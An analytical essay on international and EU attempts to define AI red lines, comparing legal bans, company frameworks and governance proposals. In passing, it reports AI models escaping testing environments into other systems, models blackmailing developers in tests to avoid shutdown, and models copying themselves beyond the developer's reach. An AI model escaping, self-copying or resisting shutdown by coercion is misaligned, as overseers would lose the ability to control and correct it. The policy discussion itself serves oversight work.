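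Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* described the planned thresholds as points at which risks would be "unacceptable" without safeguards, but the ministers used the word "severe". A country may judge a risk severe and still accept it, as when it builds a dam above a town. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, drew a similar distinction when she said that companies were setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out "where risks become severe".

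Even a completed set of thresholds would therefore not have obliged anyone to stop, but it would still have been useful. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own thresholds for help with known biological weapons, and the two differ slightly. With a shared threshold, both companies would have known when a model needs safeguards, and either would have found it harder to raise the limit just as its models approached it.

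The proposals did not lead to an agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul but adopted no thresholds, and the US and the UK did not sign the final statement. The Biden administration, which had signed in Seoul, had left office three weeks before the Paris summit. The Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on spreading the benefits of AI and also produced no shared thresholds.

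### The initiatives of autumn 2026

Governments' interest in catastrophic risk revived after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had got out of testing environments and into other organisations' systems. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Governments then signed two joint documents on frontier AI, in September and November. Neither document rules out any type of AI system or any use of AI.

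On 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. As examples of AI that is "too powerful", he gave a model that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

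Both examples had precedents. OpenAI's models had escaped, and more than one laboratory had published tests in which a model resorted to something like blackmail. Taken literally, Türk's standard would rule out some models that companies had already built.

But escaping is an unreliable measure of a model's power. A fairly weak model may escape a badly secured testing environment, and a much stronger one may stay because leaving would not help with its task. Türk's examples work better as limits on behaviour. Under such limits, a developer whose model did either thing would have to stop using the model until they had found and fixed the cause. Türk cannot impose such a rule, though, because the high commissioner has no power to bind states.

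### The call for control

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, with the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland at the head of the list. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
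2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

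The third request comes closest to a limit. It relies on future capability thresholds but doesn't specify any, and the only stated consequence of crossing one is a meeting. The meeting could matter a great deal if a company had to wait for its outcome before continuing, but the signatories did not ask for that.

The first request might do little to prevent events like those that prompted the call, in which models got past the safeguards on their tests. Testing before deployment is a good way to find out whether a product is safe to sell, but a model that can break out of a test has to be contained before the test begins.

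The leaders did write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is worded as an absolute rule, but without a definition of control it is hard to break. A company whose AI agents run thousands of experiments overnight could say that its researchers are in control because they can stop the agents in the morning.

Several of the countries that matter most had not signed by the next day, including the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates had signed. Their support shows that concern about frontier AI extends well beyond Europe. They can't make an American or Chinese company test a model before using it at home, but they could make testing a condition of selling the model in their own markets.

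### The Paris declaration

France, Japan and the UK joined the next attempt, a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

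The declaration's most concrete promise is that developers will build in ways to stop any model operations "within their control". This covers models in training and models used only inside the company, as well as released ones. The promise resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on developing AI that people cannot shut down at once.

With the words "within their control", the companies in effect promised only to be able to stop a model running on their own servers. This excludes the most worrying case, in which a model has copied itself to a stranger's computer or somebody has downloaded a copy, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

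The other promises are weaker. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example by editing an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious incidents. They also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in countries without such standards. On thresholds, the signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, which is close to what ministers planned in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

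The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Governments that adopted this idea could put pressure on companies that refused to sign, but the principles would still not list anything that a company may not do.

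### Bridgetown and the UN framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, Guterres asked UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The summit's own call to action, as Xinhua describes it, concerns investment in the Global South's AI capacity.

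The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, as well as help for countries that lack the means to apply them. The elements that allAfrica lists do not include prohibitions. Guterres does want to prohibit one use of AI, letting a machine choose whom to kill. He called the idea "absolutely unacceptable" at Bridgetown, and the next day he repeated his call for negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which would be separate from the framework.

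Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported a different kind of limit, a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She thinks the right to use it should be a condition of the sale. A small country could then set its own limit without waiting for the US and China to agree on one. The switch would not stop an AI agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from abroad, since the agent could do so even if nobody in Barbados had bought it. In that case, Mottley agreed that the laboratory behind the agent should have to pay.

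Small countries have had little influence so far. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. An agreement among all UN members would have more legitimacy than one between a few rich countries and the companies they host, but it would probably take longer to reach.

### An American bill to ban superintelligence

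The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, contains a much more direct prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

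The precursor traits would give authorities the early warning that the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition lacks, so they could step in before anyone finished training a superintelligent system.

However, systems far short of superintelligence may show the same signs. Reason ran a headline claiming that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill's supporters may find that acceptable, or even part of the purpose, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. For anyone who wants to ban only superintelligence, the choice of traits is the most important part of the bill. A trait that appears early enough to be a useful warning will probably also appear in some harmless systems.

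If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Its drafters would have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement, and scientists and campaigners have not agreed on that.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

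The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and they will almost certainly miss that deadline. In late November, Guterres was still asking them to start discussing a framework, which need not contain any red lines. If they kept to his timetable, they would finish nearly a year late. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing them.

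There has been some progress since the campaigners launched their call in September 2025. At the time of the launch, the plan for shared thresholds had failed to produce any in Paris. A year later, 20 governments suggested an international institution that could verify compliance and respond when a model crossed a threshold, and a senior UN official was using the campaign's phrase.

Most of this progress is on testing, incident reports and oversight. Governments may need all of these before they can enforce a red line, because they have to be able to measure whether it has been crossed. But they could keep improving the tests for years without deciding which results should stop a company. The proposed institution would have to make that decision, or give it to somebody else, before its thresholds could work as prohibitions.

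## Hard cases judged by each definition

Legislators, companies and campaigners drew up their lists separately, so one list may omit conduct that another forbids. The table below applies four of the lists to six cases, all set in the EU. The company column assumes a safety framework like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which concentrates on weapons and AI that automates research. The last column assumes that governments adopt the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as worded, although the campaign endorses none of them.

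| Case | Article 5 | EU systemic-risk rules | Typical company framework | Global Call's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer reads workers' emotions from their voices | Bans it | Do not cover it | Does not cover it | Do not cover it |
| A model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Does not ban it | Allow release if the provider finds the remaining risk acceptable | Allows release with adequate safeguards | Ban deployment if the model facilitates such weapons |
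| A model does most of the work of building its successor inside a company | Does not ban it | Require a risk assessment, if they apply before release | Requires more safeguards, and at some companies a halt | Ban it only without explicit human authorisation |
| An autonomous weapon selects and kills people | Exempts it | Do not cover it | Does not cover it | Ban it without meaningful human control |
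| A party sends personalised political messages to millions | Bans it only if it manipulates people and causes significant harm | Require the model's provider to assess and mitigate harmful manipulation | Usually does not cover it | Ban it if the AI persuades better than experts and manipulates large populations |
| A security service runs mass surveillance with AI | Exempts it | Do not cover it | Does not cover it | Ban it |

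Article 5 flatly bans only one of the six, and that is the one case that none of the Global Call's examples covers.

### Emotion recognition at work

A call centre that analyses its employees' voices for anger violates Article 5 whether or not the analysis harms anyone. One reason for the ban is that EU lawmakers doubted the software works, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is inconsistent. More accurate software would address that doubt, but it would worsen the European Commission's other concern, the employer's power over workers, because the employer would learn more about what its staff would rather keep to themselves. The Commission applies the ban to job applicants too. It would allow such software for staff training only if the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect anyone's job.

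The practice falls outside the other three lists partly because nobody expects emotion recognition in an office to cause a catastrophe. A small specialised program can also do it, while the systemic-risk rules and company frameworks apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Global Call's examples include mass surveillance, but monitoring one call centre hardly amounts to that.

### Help with a biological weapon

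Suppose a model without safeguards could guide a science graduate through obtaining a known pathogen, but testers almost never get useful help from it with safeguards on. Under the EU's systemic-risk rules and the typical company framework, the provider may release this model if it judges the residual risk low enough.

The Global Call's example would prohibit deploying AI that "facilitates" the development of weapons of mass destruction, with no exception for good safeguards. The developer could argue that a model that refuses to help facilitates nothing. That defence would fail once somebody got past the refusals and used the answers, whereas a company can count an occasional failure as part of the residual risk it accepted.

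Article 5 doesn't mention biological weapons, and the Commission is unlikely to propose adding them because of how it reviews the list. The European Commission's *On the need to review the list of prohibited AI practices* (2026) sets two conditions for a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or the rights in the EU Charter, and other EU law must leave a gap. Helping someone start an epidemic would surely meet the first condition, since the Charter protects the right to life, but the second would be harder to meet. When one member state suggested banning AI meant for developing or spreading malware, the Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger. It could say the same about biological weapons, because Article 55 already makes providers assess and mitigate such risks. The omission therefore doesn't mean that the EU finds the danger acceptable.

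### A model that builds its successor

In this case, AI agents choose the experiments and write the training code for a company's next model, and a manager approves the overall plan. The four lists differ mainly in which stage they regulate.

The provider has duties under Article 55 if the model doing the work is already on sale in Europe, but the Act's research exemption may apply instead if the company keeps the model purely for research. A company's strongest model could therefore have the fewest legal duties while it is doing the most to speed up AI research.

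Company frameworks cover internal use. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at its top threshold for this danger, but Anthropic's does not. The Global Call's example depends on authorisation, so the manager's approval would probably make the project legal, however large it was.

### A weapon that chooses whom to kill

Even if the Act did not exempt military systems, Article 5 would not prohibit autonomous weapons, because weapons aren't on its list. According to the European Commission, a military system comes under the Act when it is used for law enforcement, even temporarily. If a police force borrowed an armed military drone that scanned the faces in a square, found a wanted man and shot him, the scanning might breach Article 5, but only other laws, such as criminal and human rights law, would cover the shooting.

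Company frameworks leave out autonomous weapons because of who uses them. The frameworks mostly cover criminals who misuse a model and models that act on their own, not armies that buy one. Companies restrict military customers through contracts instead. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Anthropic took some commercial risk to defend these limits, which are not among the thresholds in its safety framework.

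Only the Global Call's example addresses the weapon directly, and its verdict depends on whether a person keeps meaningful control over the killing.

### Personalised political persuasion

A political party uses an AI model to write a different message to each of five million voters, who have all given it permission to use their data. Whether this is legal under Article 5 depends partly on whether the messages persuade or manipulate. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves, and manipulation as usually covert and often exploiting psychological weaknesses. An accurate message to a nurse about the party's plans for hospitals is persuasion, but one from an invented colleague who claims to have lost her job under the current government looks much more like manipulation.

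But even the invented colleague may not breach Article 5, because a lie that persuades a voter to switch parties may not cause the voter significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions that wider harm to society may compound these harms. Respondents to a Commission consultation suggested banning AI-generated personas in political messaging, but the Commission concluded that such personas did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban.

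A separate EU regulation on political advertising fills part of the gap. It allows targeting only with data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose, and it forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or health. These rules protect voters' data but do not stop a campaign from lying.

The systemic-risk rules instead put the duty on model providers. Providers that have signed the Code must consider whether their models enable harmful manipulation, but the parties that use the models have no such duty. Most company frameworks don't cover harmful manipulation.

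The Global Call's example requires superhuman skill as well as scale, so it does not apply to a model that is only as persuasive as a good campaign worker, however many people the model reaches. This seems a mistake if the worry is about elections. A model could change the minds of 1% of the five million without outperforming a human campaigner, and those 50,000 votes would be enough to decide many close contests.

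### Surveillance by a security service

The AI Act's national security exemption covers a security service that uses AI to track the movements and messages of a whole population. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, so it also covers a private contractor working for the service. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that governments cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security, but that ruling has limited effect here because the Act itself contains the exemption.

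The exemption applies only if the purpose is really national security, which includes preventing terrorism but not, for example, road safety. If the service began using its system to catch burglars, that would be law enforcement, and the Act would apply. Article 5 might then restrict live facial recognition and some crime prediction, though not the surveillance as a whole.

The Global Call's example has no exemption for security services, so the difference here is whom the rule binds. Contracts like Anthropic's can also restrict a government customer, but a ban on mass domestic surveillance does not protect people in other countries.

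### Rights and catastrophe

Roughly speaking, Article 5 is meant to protect rights and the company frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, though this contrast is too simple to describe the EU and everyone else in general. The Commission's conditions for a new ban refer to values and rights and don't require a minimum number of victims, while companies' most serious thresholds mostly concern mass casualties or a loss of control.

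The EU AI Act contains rules on systemic risk, which it defines to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety. The Global Call's examples include social scoring and AI systems that pretend to be human, both of which can be objectionable without threatening anyone's life.

Children's safety is the clearest example of red lines covering harms short of catastrophe. Both Article 5 and the Global Call's examples would stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material. The Global Call's example also proposes that developers of AI for children assess its effects on children's rights before release and keep monitoring it afterwards, on the ground that the harm builds up and may not show at once. The European Commission has a similar concern about AI companions that encourage children to become emotionally dependent on them. It thinks the damage could spread beyond individual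 children, for example through higher healthcare costs.

Article 5, the Code and the Global Call's examples all include manipulation, but they use the word for different things. Article 5 would apply to a chatbot that manipulated one lonely person into harming themselves, whereas the Code is meant for risks that spread at scale. The political messages fall between the two, because each of five million voters might suffer too little harm for Article 5 to apply, even if the messages changed the result of the election.

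The same surveillance practice can be both a violation of rights and a catastrophe. People normally correct a bad government through elections, courts, journalism and protest. A security service that can identify every organiser before the first meeting may be able to disable all of these. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the philosophical literature on existential risk includes "unrecoverable dystopias" as well as extinction, although the paper itself uses "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction.

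East Germany's collapse gives some reason to doubt that surveillance can make a regime permanent, since its secret police had tens of thousands of officers and even more informers. But those officers could leak secrets or refuse orders, and an AI system that did their work might do neither. Nobody can put a probability on permanent entrenchment, so a case for a ban on this ground, unlike one based on privacy, has to resemble Gardiner's argument, which relies on the outcome being realistic and unacceptable.

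The EU's national security exemption is more serious than it looks. The EU bans many forms of social control because they violate rights, but it exempts the agencies best placed to make those violations irreversible. Governments insisted on keeping control of national security, and the distinction between rights violations and catastrophes does not explain why.

### Which harms should come first

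Despite the overlap, people still disagree about priorities. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on the dangers of large AI models and sorted them into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and the exploitation of workers. They argue that governments neglected this evidence at events such as the UK's AI Safety Summit and concentrated on speculative catastrophes instead. The documented harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, who also have little say in how companies build AI or governments regulate it.

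A related complaint comes from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions whether they are the most important. It notes that misinformation campaigns were causing damage in Kenya before today's language models existed.

Some critics also suspect that talk of existential risk serves the interests of AI companies. But a company can also gain from playing down catastrophe, so companies' motives are a poor guide to which harms matter more. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that it helps those companies by encouraging a race and weakening calls for regulation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs,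 was instead sceptical of futuristic predictions and argued that current problems deserved full attention. Meta later refused to sign the EU's Code, whose safety chapter is mostly about catastrophic risks.

People on the other side of the dispute can point to the table, which shows that Article 5 bans AI that reads workers' emotions but not AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, fears that people may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes with AI. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence. Legislators can ban a harmful workplace practice after they discover it, just as they banned nudifier apps, but a ban would come too late after an irreversible disaster.

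This is a strong argument for acting early if the disaster is realistic, which many critics dispute. In 2024, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Since then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have escaped during testing, although an escape that the model's developers notice and end falls far short of destroying humanity.

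The possible size of a disaster is only one consideration in choosing which rules to adopt. A ban on emotion recognition helps current workers, costs little and is fairly easy to apply. A limit on AI self-improvement might prevent something far worse, but nobody has agreed on how to define it. A government could sensibly adopt the ban while still working on the limit. It has to choose only if the two compete for attention, money or staff.

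### Whether attention to one crowds out the other

The best evidence so far concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. They then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

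Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants in every group considered these immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a sign of possible distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

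This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and it is not evidence about what legislators and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

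Campaigners who want limits on catastrophic risk might gain support by talking about present harms too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health or relationships.

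The evidence is thinner for what governments do. Swoboda and colleagues find the claim of distraction "largely unsupported". They note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk too, Senate Bill 53. They also cite continued funding for organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023, for example, a few months after warnings of extinction were widely reported, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years.

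These examples show that attention to catastrophe doesn't always push out other concerns. They can't show what would have happened without that attention, and the League might have received even more. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, though that doesn't make the examples wrong. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might spend money removing biased material from its training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

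In the EU, the 2026 amendments give little support to either side. They banned nudifiers in the same summer that the AI Office gained its powers over catastrophic risk, but they also postponed the high-risk rules, which deal mostly with present harms. The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready, so there is no sign that fear of catastrophe caused it.

Competition for staff is more likely. The AI Office supervises both chatbots such as Grok and the most capable models, so it could have to act against a chatbot that undresses people in photographs while investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped models. Neglecting either task for lack of staff would be much better evidence of crowding out than any survey.

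## Who sets the line and who judges whether it is crossed

For a limit on AI to work, someone must have the power to set it, check whether it has been crossed, impose a penalty and change the limit. Drink-driving law gives all four powers to people other than the driver. A legislature sets the alcohol limit and is the only body that can change it, the police measure the driver's breath, and a court imposes the penalty. The AI schemes compared so far assign these powers very differently.

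| Power | Article 5 | EU systemic-risk rules | Seoul commitments | Proposed international red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the limit | European Parliament and national governments | Each provider, within duties that EU law sets | Each company | Governments, by treaty |
| Judging whether someone has crossed it | National authorities or the AI Office, then the courts | The provider, then the AI Office | The company | An international inspection body |
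| Enforcing it | The same authorities, with fines and withdrawal orders | The AI Office, with fines, restrictions and recalls | The company, unless a law such as California's makes it follow its framework | National regulators, with licences and penalties |
| Changing it | European Parliament and national governments, by a new law | The provider, if the AI Office accepts the change | The company, if it publishes its reasons | Presumably the states that join the treaty |

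The last column shows what the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* propose. They want a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it. They suggest modelling that body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

A company that signed the Seoul commitments sets its own limits and controls the only test of whether it has crossed them. The power to change a limit can undo the other three powers. In February 2026, Anthropic could replace its promise to pause because it needed no outsider's consent. A company that wants to relax Article 5 of the EU AI Act has to persuade the European Parliament and most national governments. The need for their agreement can also keep a badly drafted ban in force for years.

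To judge whether a line has been crossed, an authority needs information, and even one with wide legal powers over a model can depend on the developer to report that something has gone wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the July escape of its models to the AI Office and also announced it publicly.

### Who has a good claim to decide

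Elected legislators have the most obvious claim to set the line, because voters can remove them. But they can be slow. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a technology that transforms every area of policy. Legislators sometimes act faster. The EU adopted its ban on nudifiers about seven months after the Grok scandal, helped by a visible harm and a suitable law already under negotiation.

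A legislature also gets its mandate only from its own country's voters. If an American company's model helped someone start a pandemic, people in Kenya, who cannot vote for members of Congress, would die too.

Companies know the most about their models, but they profit from releasing them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society.

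| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The statement about companies alone scored lowest. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in private business, so company staff might have answered differently.

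How much a conflict of interest matters depends on what the company is deciding. A company needs no mandate to refuse to sell its model for some purpose, just as a chemist needs none to turn down an order for explosives. But when it accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, it does so on behalf of everyone who might fall ill.

Scientists who don't work for the companies have less to gain from a release. They can estimate how much a model would help a poisoner, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many poisonings a society should accept. Similarly, a toxicologist can estimate how many cancers a pesticide will cause but has no special authority on whether cheaper food is worth them. The experts in the survey seem to have recognised this, as they only mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), about as much as borrowing thresholds from other industries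 (0.61) or weighing costs against benefits (0.59).

The public bears the risk, but the experts were much keener on input from academics (1.43) than from the public (0.66). Some warned that people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public whether a model's safeguards work, but it is still worth asking people how much risk they are willing to bear, since they know that better than anyone else.

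### How much risk people say they would accept

Pollsters usually ask people whether AI worries them, not what limits they want on it. The Lowy Institute, for example, found that 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. Someone who gives that answer might want a ban or only slightly better testing.

A survey of 933 Australians came closer to the question. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The survey also offered trade-offs:

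- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

These answers are hard to reconcile. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of death that Noetel gives for a commercial flight, 1 in 30 million. Yet if the same people answered both questions, at least 44% expected airline safety and did not reject the 1% gamble (94 + 50 − 100 = 44), though some of them may have been undecided. But the gamble offered a large benefit in return for the risk, while the aviation question offered none for accepting more risk. If tolerance depends this much on the benefit, no survey will find a single level of risk that the public considers acceptable.

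The comparison with aviation has another problem. A flight lasts a few hours and passengers choose to board, whereas the expert forecasts that Noetel cites, a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe, cover the whole period to 2100 and everyone alive in it. The figure of 4,000 in the title depends on how one converts between these two kinds of risk. The answers about delay don't depend on that conversion, so they are better evidence that many people would give up a lot of progress for safety.

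The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, whose top three choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth, although they were the first choice of the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do. The exact ranking may not be reliable, because the institute campaigns against superintelligence and respondents read a description of the controversy before answering. In Australia, only 23% of people polled trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

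Many people would apparently like scientists to decide how much risk is acceptable, even though scientists have no special authority on that question. A citizens' assembly could divide the work better. Scientists would explain the risks, and a randomly chosen group of people would spend several days discussing which risks they would accept and for what benefit. If several assemblies gave similar answers, legislators would have a firmer basis for their decisions than replies to a hypothetical question.

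### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) argued in public about who may limit the use of AI. Their contract barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had threatened both to force the company to hand over the technology and to exclude it from future defence work. According to DW, they would have used Cold War legislation to compel the company. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Claude was essential to the military and the other that Anthropic was a security risk.

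The department argued that operational decisions belong to the government. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms," an official wrote in a post quoted by The Free Press Journal. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting either of the forbidden uses and said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Common Dreams.

The department had a strong point about democracy, since Americans elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't object in the middle of an operation.

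Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits on different grounds. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because AI was not yet reliable enough to control them. More reliable models could therefore remove much of his objection to the weapons, but not to the surveillance.

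Even if the department wanted neither use, the wording mattered because, as Fortune (2026) suggested, the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. For example, an agency might buy the location records of millions of phones from a data broker and have Claude work out who attends which church. If the purchase is lawful, the department's wording would allow this, but Anthropic might well call it mass surveillance.

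The two sides were therefore also arguing about who judges whether a use is allowed. Under "all lawful purposes", government lawyers would decide, often in secret. Anthropic complained that the final offer contained "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". If so, the department would also have gained the power to change the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days after it replaced its promise to pause. The next day, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

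The lawsuits were about whether the government may punish a supplier over its terms, a narrower question than who should limit military AI. The department had a good case for choosing a supplier based on its terms, but a much weaker one for compelling or punishing a supplier whose terms it disliked. But Anthropic's limits applied only to customers who wanted Claude, and a government can buy from another company. Congress could write both limits into law so that they applied whichever company supplied the model. The department could then no longer object that a private company had imposed them.

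### Taking the judgement away from companies

The proposals for outside judges mostly concern catastrophic risk. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside each company, and let the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

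A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop it |
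|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | A court, if a verifier finds the model too dangerous and a state or federal attorney general asks |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, assisted by accredited verifiers | A court, at the government's request |
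| Global Call's suggestion | An international body | National regulators |

### The court test

The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. The bill's use of the word "imminent" is a large part of the problem. If evaluators found that a model due for release the following week could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company's lawyers could argue that no catastrophe was imminent, because anyone who tried would still need months in a laboratory. Thousands of people might have used the model by the time a catastrophe was imminent.

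The bill also places the burden of proof on the government, whereas IDAIS wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross a red line. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the government would be unable to prove its case and the company could release the model.

In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). A requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe in court looks like a retreat from that request, although a law could give an agency this authority and still require a judge to confirm its decisions.

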